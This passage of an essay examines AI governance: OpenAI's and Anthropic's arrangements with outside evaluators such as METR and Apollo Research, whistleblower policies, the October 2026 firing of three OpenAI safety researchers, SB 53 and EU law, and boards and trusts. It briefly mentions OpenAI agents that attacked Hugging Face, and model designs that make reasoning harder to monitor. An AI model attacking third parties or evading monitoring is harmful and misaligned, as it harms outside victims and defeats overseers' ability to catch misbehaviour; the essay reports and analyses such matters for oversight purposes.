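Transluce says that OpenAI has not given it what Altman promised, and that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from other researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

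If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. An engineer who isn't on the list and believes that her team ignored an alarming test result can't raise it with Apollo Research in confidence, because Apollo Research would have to tell her employer that she had come forward. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can prove it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often. But the arrangement does little to ease most of the fears that keep employees silent.

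The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is just as serious. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. But if it found that the model behaved like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, it could tell OpenAI's safety committee but not the public. The public would then depend on the committee to act.

Explaining the limits, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors in September, which include time for the company to fix a problem before the assessor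 makes it public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Some of these reasons are good. A report that revealed an unfixed security flaw would help attackers, and a company that lets outsiders examine its most valuable secrets may sensibly begin with a short trial. OpenAI and Transluce plan to broaden access in early 2027. The need for a trial explains why the first phase is short and narrow, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should know which employees talk to the evaluators. Anthropic has equally valuable secrets and encourages its staff to talk to METR.

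Goodfire's role raises a different doubt, because Mowshowitz says it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but people who help a company improve its training and report mainly to its researchers are closer to the second of the three lines than to independent auditors.

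### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

Gyges thinks Anthropic's scheme fails for a more basic reason, its choice of evaluator. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also accepts free use of models, which would cost a great deal at market prices. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects the money was meant for METR all along but admits he can't prove it. Anthropic could also end the arrangement whenever it liked.

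METR's funding and disclosure policies partly address this concern. According to its website, it relies mainly on donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is therefore much more ambitious than METR's earlier description of its own role.

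Friendships and shared offices are harder to deal with than money, because few people outside the industry understand how to test these models. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might exclude most of the competent evaluators. The better test is whether METR publishes things that Anthropic would rather not read, and it has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier review, which METR (2026) published in May, appeared in an original and an updated version. The update reflected changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report. If METR had only wanted to please Anthropic, it would not have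 published the original version.

For the other November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team with employee-like access studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds better AI, and some people called for new regulation. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR listed, as far as it could, the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

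Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would be useful to every competitor. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, so its ability and integrity matter more as its access deepens. In October Anthropic promised to redact only narrow categories of information, yet METR writes that for this assessment Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. The assessment may have had its own terms, but the difference is large enough that one of the two organisations should explain it.

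### What fuller assurance would require

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues set out a more demanding standard in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information. Testing a model is only part of an audit, because a company with a model that performs well in tests might still have poor security, or a good safety policy that its staff don't follow.

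Brundage and his colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest level, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels depend partly on technology that does not exist yet.

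OpenAI's first phase is near the bottom of this scale, with short projects that rely on data and staff the company has approved. METR's work at Anthropic is broader and has no announced end date, so it is probably somewhat higher. Neither arrangement would reliably catch a company that set out to hide something. The laptops and internal tools METR uses belong to Anthropic, and METR's staff cannot easily find a document they do not know exists. Employees who are free to talk to the evaluators are the best protection against such concealment.

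The Gujarat experiment suggests some cheaper improvements. METR already avoids taking fees from the companies it examines, and other evaluators could be paid from a fund that all the leading companies contribute to. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of a model. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder because so few organisations can do the work, but a body that the companies do not control could still choose among them. The same evaluators could also work at several companies and compare them. METR began to do this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

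None of this removes the company's power to end an evaluator's access. The owner of the Millstone nuclear station could not send its overseers away until the regulator was satisfied. An AI company could accept part of this constraint without waiting for a law. It could sign a multi-year contract that it has no right to end because of an unwelcome finding, and agree in advance on which evaluator would take over if the first one left.

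## How have AI companies treated staff who raised concerns?

Whether employees talk freely to an outside evaluator depends largely on what happened to colleagues who spoke up. Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, where several former employees have described their treatment. In 2024 the company dropped exit agreements that had kept former employees quiet, and in January 2026 it published a revised policy to protect staff who raise concerns. That autumn it fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

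### Vested shares in return for silence

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

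An ordinary confidentiality agreement protects particular secrets, such as how a company trains a model. OpenAI's agreement went further and stopped former employees from saying that the company's leaders neglected safety, even if they revealed no secret. It also misled outsiders. When dozens of people leave a company and none criticises it, outsiders may reasonably be reassured only if those people could have spoken without losing a fortune.

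Altman said within days that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. OpenAI removed the clause and released former employees from their promises. The clause could have done harm even if OpenAI never enforced it, because the company had no need to take equity from people who stayed quiet for fear of losing it.

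The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it covers illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four things:

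- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- Companies should let current and former employees discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- If these routes fail, companies should not retaliate against someone who makes confidential information about risks public.

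According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's new Safety and Security Committee. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for accusing the company of recklessness but offering few details. That was fair, though people who believe they are bound by confidentiality agreements can hardly give many. Without those details, readers had to decide whether to trust the signatories.

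### What resignations reveal, and whose views they leave out

Some people leave AI companies to speak more freely. Miles Brundage, who later proposed standards for auditing AI companies, resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reports that he objected to increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. He also thought his warnings would be taken more seriously if he worked for a nonprofit, because people often dismiss industry warnings as hype. Kokotajlo likewise described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risks. In August 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term AI risks had left.

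A resignation is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because someone who gives up a very well-paid job probably believes what she says about it. But she may be mistaken about why the company made a decision, or she may have lost an argument she deserved to lose. When a team shrinks by half, outsiders learn that something is wrong between the team and the company's leaders, but not who is right.

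Resignations also don't show what most of the staff think. Satisfied employees have no reason to publish their views. Some unhappy employees stay because they need the salary, are waiting for shares to vest or depend on their employer for a visa. Others stay because they think they can do more good inside the company, and a critic who leaves loses access to the information and meetings that made her criticism useful.

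Staff sometimes raise concerns about the speed of AI development in public without resigning. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer were among the signatories and that OpenAI's own account shared the letter. Because some leaders also signed, the letter provides little evidence of how safe staff feel when they disagree with their leaders.

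### What OpenAI's policy promises

When OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026, it had run an anonymous, 24-hour Integrity Line since April 2024. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society, even if the harm would not be catastrophic and no law has been broken. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. At least inside the company, this definition removes the limitation that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about.

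Suppose an engineer thinks testers had too little time to examine a model before its launch. OpenAI's policy encourages her to discuss this with colleagues first, because such questions need a lot of context. She can also take it to the Compliance team at any time, openly or through the Integrity Line. If she stays anonymous, Compliance can still exchange messages with her, and OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify her.

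Her concern then follows a different path from a report of fraud or harassment.

| | Suspected misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | Investigators, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Legal or Security | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke the law or company policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
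| Formal investigation | Yes, unless the report is too vague | No |
| What the employee hears | Normally an update within 30 days, and the outcome as far as privacy allows | That the review has ended |
| Role of the board | The Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations | Compliance may pass the concern to the Safety and Security Committee |

One reason to treat safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct is that an investigator can find out whether someone falsified an invoice, but not whether a model will hurt someone next year. Yet the question OpenAI asks about safety concerns is narrow. If senior executives knew about the short testing period and approved the launch anyway, Compliance can conclude that the proper people made the decision and close the matter. The same reasoning could have closed the matter at the Countess of Chester Hospital, where the executives with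 authority to decide had heard the doctors' suspicions.

Compliance is also in the second of the three lines, whose staff are never fully independent of management. The policy gives the engineer no direct route to the board's safety committee, so if her complaint is about senior executives, she depends on Compliance to bypass them and take it to the committee.

OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and an employee who gets a poor review may find it hard to show that the review was retaliation. Boeing's inspectors had a similar problem with salaries and the order of layoffs. After some kinds of misconduct report, OpenAI may contact the employee 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated against her. Its examples of such reports include those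 about harassment and retaliation, but not those about AI safety.

OpenAI's policy lets staff go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company. It does not give them the same freedom to go to journalists or outside evaluators, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and mishandling restricted data as misconduct. Confidentiality agreements still cover trade secrets. Of the four requests in the "Right to Warn" letter, OpenAI has met the first by dropping its exit agreements and part of the second by running an anonymous line, but it has not agreed to the fourth.

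### What other companies had published

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its whistleblowing policy, which lets outsiders read and criticise it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. The other six included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute added that OpenAI published the policy only after the reports about its exit agreements.

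Anthropic had published some commitments but not the full policy. In its October 2024 safety framework, the company promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework to the executive responsible for it, and a route to the board if the report was about that executive. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. In July 2024, one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, had already acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained such clauses, and said that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

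Anthropic's framework improved on OpenAI's policy by requiring, in one specified case, that a report be able to bypass the responsible executive. But it was also narrower, because it covered only breaches of the framework and not an engineer's concern that the framework itself was inadequate. Google and Meta have long had public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation. These codes are useful to an employee who reports bribery, but they don't specify who would judge a researcher's concern about a dangerous but lawful model.

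Publishing internal rules lets employees compare their employer's promises with a rival's before they accept a job, and lets outsiders notice if the company later weakens a promise. A company that does not publish its rules may still have good ones.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, that Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

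A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they acted within their jobs and the company's working norms. Together with their posts on social media, the letter gives a separate account of each dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and the company was still developing its rules as the work went on.
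- Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can notice when a model plans to misbehave. He says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he consulted his managers, coordinated with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
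- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

In the letter, the three also deny a rumour that they gave *The Information* the material for a September article about OpenAI's Astra model. The article suggested that new designs might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and the three say it damaged their own efforts to limit such designs. They had also heard a rumour about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

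OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denies abandoning its promises on safety.

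### What is still unknown

OpenAI and the researchers disagree most clearly about the company's policies, which OpenAI calls clear. The researchers say the company was still working out how those policies applied to outside investigators. The written rules from that summer and Korbak's messages might settle the dispute in his case. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons for any of the dismissals, so outsiders do not know what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, whether it caused any harm, or whether colleagues had done the same things and only been warned.

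Some circumstances favour OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni do not deny communicating extensively with outsiders, and people who do this can misjudge what they may share even when they mean well. Wang admits opening a message she should not have seen. Two of OpenAI's most senior researchers had signed the letter about pacing AI, so support for caution was evidently not enough to get someone fired.

Other points favour the researchers. If Korbak and Balesni have accurately described what OpenAI told them, its stated reasons concerned contact with safety organisations, which was part of their work. Wang's case sounds quite different, yet OpenAI covered all three with one general statement, which makes it harder to judge whether any of the penalties was proportionate.

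In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other supporters of whistleblowers argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. The dismissals came two days after the company signed the White House accord on outside evaluation. The timing is weak evidence, since an investigation may well have begun before the accord. The argument also relies on the researchers' account of why they lost their jobs, which OpenAI disputes. The article's stronger point is that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. When a company is slow to report its own incidents, the public depends more on its staff.

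The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI did continue working with METR, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. But the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the dismissals affected them.

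### Why an unexplained dismissal can silence people

An unexplained firing can make staff at OpenAI more cautious even without proof of retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her employer punishes people for talking to outside evaluators. She thinks a company that does so would have a 30% chance in a given year of abruptly firing, without explanation, someone who had worked with evaluators. For a company that does not, she puts the chance at 5%, since people who work with evaluators are sometimes fired for breaking rules. Of 200 companies like hers, 20 would punish such contact, and six of those would fire someone in this way, as would nine of the other 180. After seeing such a firing at her company, she should therefore raise her estimate from 10% to six in 15, or 40%.

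She still thinks the innocent explanation is more likely, but a 40% risk is enough to make her cancel a conversation with METR, especially if she is unsure about her own concern and her shares are valuable. The letter adds that when a company starts to punish conduct that was normal the month before, employees can't tell which of their other habits could now get them punished, so they avoid anything similar.

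In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had earlier sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI later told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

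In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

In each case OpenAI named an offence and the employee suspected another motive. These cases do not establish a pattern of retaliation, because large companies fire people regularly and journalists take more interest when the person worked on safety. Aschenbrenner's account does show why a firing can involve both misconduct and retaliation. An employee may have broken a rule, and the company may still have chosen the harshest penalty because the employee had annoyed its leaders.

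Morrison and Milliken found that employees link a colleague's objection to later misfortune even when the two are unrelated. Wang encouraged her former colleagues to make that link when she wrote that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be next. Her warning may be justified, but it may also add to the fear that she and the others say they want to prevent.

### Protecting secrets without frightening staff

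OpenAI needs to be able to punish people who mishandle information, including its safety researchers, who often know about unfixed security flaws and ways to make a model dangerous. Leaked training methods would help competitors and perhaps hostile governments. A company also will not open its internal systems to outside evaluators such as METR if it expects the contents to reach the press.

Exempting anyone with a safety motive from discipline would therefore be a mistake, because most people who share too much believe they have a good reason, and a company cannot easily verify motives. But a company can make its discipline more credible to other employees in several ways.

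The first step is to write down what staff may tell evaluators and who can approve other disclosures. The three researchers asked for this in their letter. It would also help OpenAI, which could more easily justify punishing someone who had broken a published rule. Pilots who report to NASA likewise know beforehand which reports it will pass on with their names attached.

Someone other than the decision-maker could also review the dismissal of any employee who had raised a concern or worked with an evaluator, much as a board of executives reviewed serious discipline at Millstone. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could ask an outside lawyer to find out which rule each researcher had broken and how the company had treated similar breaches by staff outside safety. If the lawyer found that a marketing manager had received only a warning for sending a confidential document to a consultant,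 dismissing Korbak for something similar would look much worse.

Such a review could state whether the evidence supported each dismissal without publishing any secrets, and the three researchers could agree to let OpenAI discuss their cases. A company may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public, including their privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but it can still show the evidence to someone its staff would believe.

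### What the law adds

California has gone furthest in the United States towards protecting employees who fear that a lawful model is dangerous. Its AI safety law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees at the leading AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

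The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A researcher who thinks a chatbot is encouraging some teenagers to harm themselves would probably have to rely on older laws, which mostly require her to suspect a legal violation.

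SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously, update them every month on their report, and inform the company's officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. These rules address both the fear of punishment and the belief that speaking up is futile. They also go further than OpenAI's general procedure for safety concerns, in which the company promises only to tell the employee when the review has ended.

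An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule suits cases where the company had mixed motives. Someone in Aschenbrenner's position would not have to prove that she had broken no rules, and the company would have to show that it would have fired her even without the memo.

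In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. According to OpenAI's policy for its European staff, the directive protects people who go public if the authorities failed to act in time, or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public or has reason to expect retaliation or the destruction of evidence. But most of the leading AI companies' researchers work in the United States and would probably get little help from it.

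A bill before the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect AI whistleblowers throughout the country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| | SB 53 (California) | EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
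|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors, applicants and others | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU laws | Violations of federal law, security flaws, and failure to respond to serious dangers |
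| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, and certain colleagues who can investigate | Their company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, Congress and their superiors |

None of the three includes an outside evaluator such as METR among the people an employee can tell. SB 53 probably covers the jobs Korbak and Balesni held. But if OpenAI did fire them for what they told outside safety organisations, the law's special protection would probably not apply, because those organisations are neither government authorities nor part of OpenAI. Either man would have a stronger case if he could show that he had raised the same danger with a superior and that this contributed to his dismissal.

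This gap matters more as companies bring evaluators into their offices. An attorney general can sue a company but may have nobody who can tell whether a test result is alarming, while METR has that expertise but no legal powers. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked for a way to raise concerns with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise. Legislators could provide this by approving certain evaluators to receive employees' concerns in confidence, and requiring them to protect trade secrets and report serious dangers to the regulator.

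## Can a board, a trust or a published safety policy restrain a company's leaders?

Employees, outside evaluators and safety committees can warn a company's leaders, but the leaders usually decide what happens next. AI companies have tried to restrain their leaders by giving a board or a trust legal power over them, and by publishing policies on when work on a model must stop. But legal power achieves little if the people who hold it cannot get others to go along with them. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but it took him back within five days.

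### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI's directors formally had more freedom than those of almost any other company. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors could not vote them out, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said in a public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example.

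Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft then offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. By Tuesday night Altman had his job back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

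The employees had several reasons to side with Altman. They knew him as a successful leader and knew almost nothing of what the board held against him. Many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable, because they could leave without losing their salaries. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to cheer the dismissal or to feel strongly about it.

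Toner gave a fuller explanation on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board and misled it, including about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. They had planned the dismissal in secret because they expected him to undermine them if he found out. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, but according to OpenAI's summary, it found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check it against Toner's account.

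If the board had presented its evidence on the first day and had a respected successor ready, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter calling for Altman's return. But the board would still have faced investors who wanted him back and a rival employer offering jobs to the staff. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the leaders left after the regulator had shut the reactors, when keeping those leaders was losing the company money. OpenAI's directors had no regulator supporting them, and dismissing Altman threatened to ruin the company.

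### What OpenAI's safety committee can do

In May 2024 OpenAI's new board created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its members. He left it in September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, rather than by management. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

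The committee gained a firmer footing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. They let it proceed on conditions, among them:

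- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards, and even halt a release that the company's own rules would allow.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board.
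- The company must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance of significant changes to how it governs itself.

The power to halt a release is smaller than the power to dismiss a chief executive, and probably easier to use. Employees who would have followed Altman to Microsoft are unlikely to resign because a model comes out a month late. The conditions also give the committee outside support, since an attorney general could object if executives ignored the committee.

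Its independence is less secure. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nearly the same people judged the company and ran it. Even with a second director who served only the Foundation, most of the Foundation's board would still hold both positions. Shortly after the restructuring, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, executives may be anticipating what the committee would refuse, or the committee may simply be approving everything.

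### Anthropic's trust

In 2023 Anthropic, already a public benefit corporation, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors. It started with the right to choose one of five, and Anthropic planned for this to grow to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. The trust's first choices were Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix.

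The trustees cannot stop a release or dismiss the chief executive. They can only elect directors who might, and those directors could end up in the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023. The trust does protect its directors from the shareholders, who cannot simply replace them.

However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described in 2023. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. But investors would have most reason to use these provisions when the trust's directors were costing them money, which is also when the public would most need the trust to keep its powers.

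Anthropic then sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. These figures imply that the new shares made up only about 5% of the company, so their buyers could not rewrite the trust by themselves, though they could add their votes to those of earlier investors.

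The listing made it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. They need 2% of the shares in a private company, which would have cost about $35 billion at the first day's price, but shares worth $2 million are enough in a listed one. A wealthy critic could now buy enough shares to sue. However, the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Shareholders could also sue a cautious board for neglecting profits. People who own no shares, including those a model might harm, still cannot sue on this ground.

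Listed American companies must also tell the public within four business days when a director leaves or the company amends its charter. This would make it harder than before to quietly change the trust's power over the board.

### Promises a company can rewrite

A published safety policy could in principle restrain leaders without anyone having to confront them, because they would have agreed in advance when to stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the best-known attempt. It required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and committed the company to pause training, whatever its competitors did, if its models advanced faster than its ability to make them safe.

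In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not followed with rules for all companies, and that a company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced the regular risk reports that METR later reviewed. *Time* reported that the company still promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

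The argument about competitors is serious, because if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the careless one will build the most capable models. But any company can describe itself as careful, so Anthropic's rivals can use the same argument. OpenAI had already reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The promise to delay only when ahead is also weak because Anthropic decides whether it is ahead.

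Anthropic's old policy allowed the company to change it with the board's approval after consulting the trust, so the company did not break the policy by changing it. A company with that power is most tempted to use it just before its rules become burdensome. Neither the trust nor the directors it had chosen kept the commitment in place, perhaps because they agreed with the company's reasons. California's SB 53 did not prevent the change either. Under that law, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes or risk a fine, but it may change the framework as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and justifies it.

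On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI to develop faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

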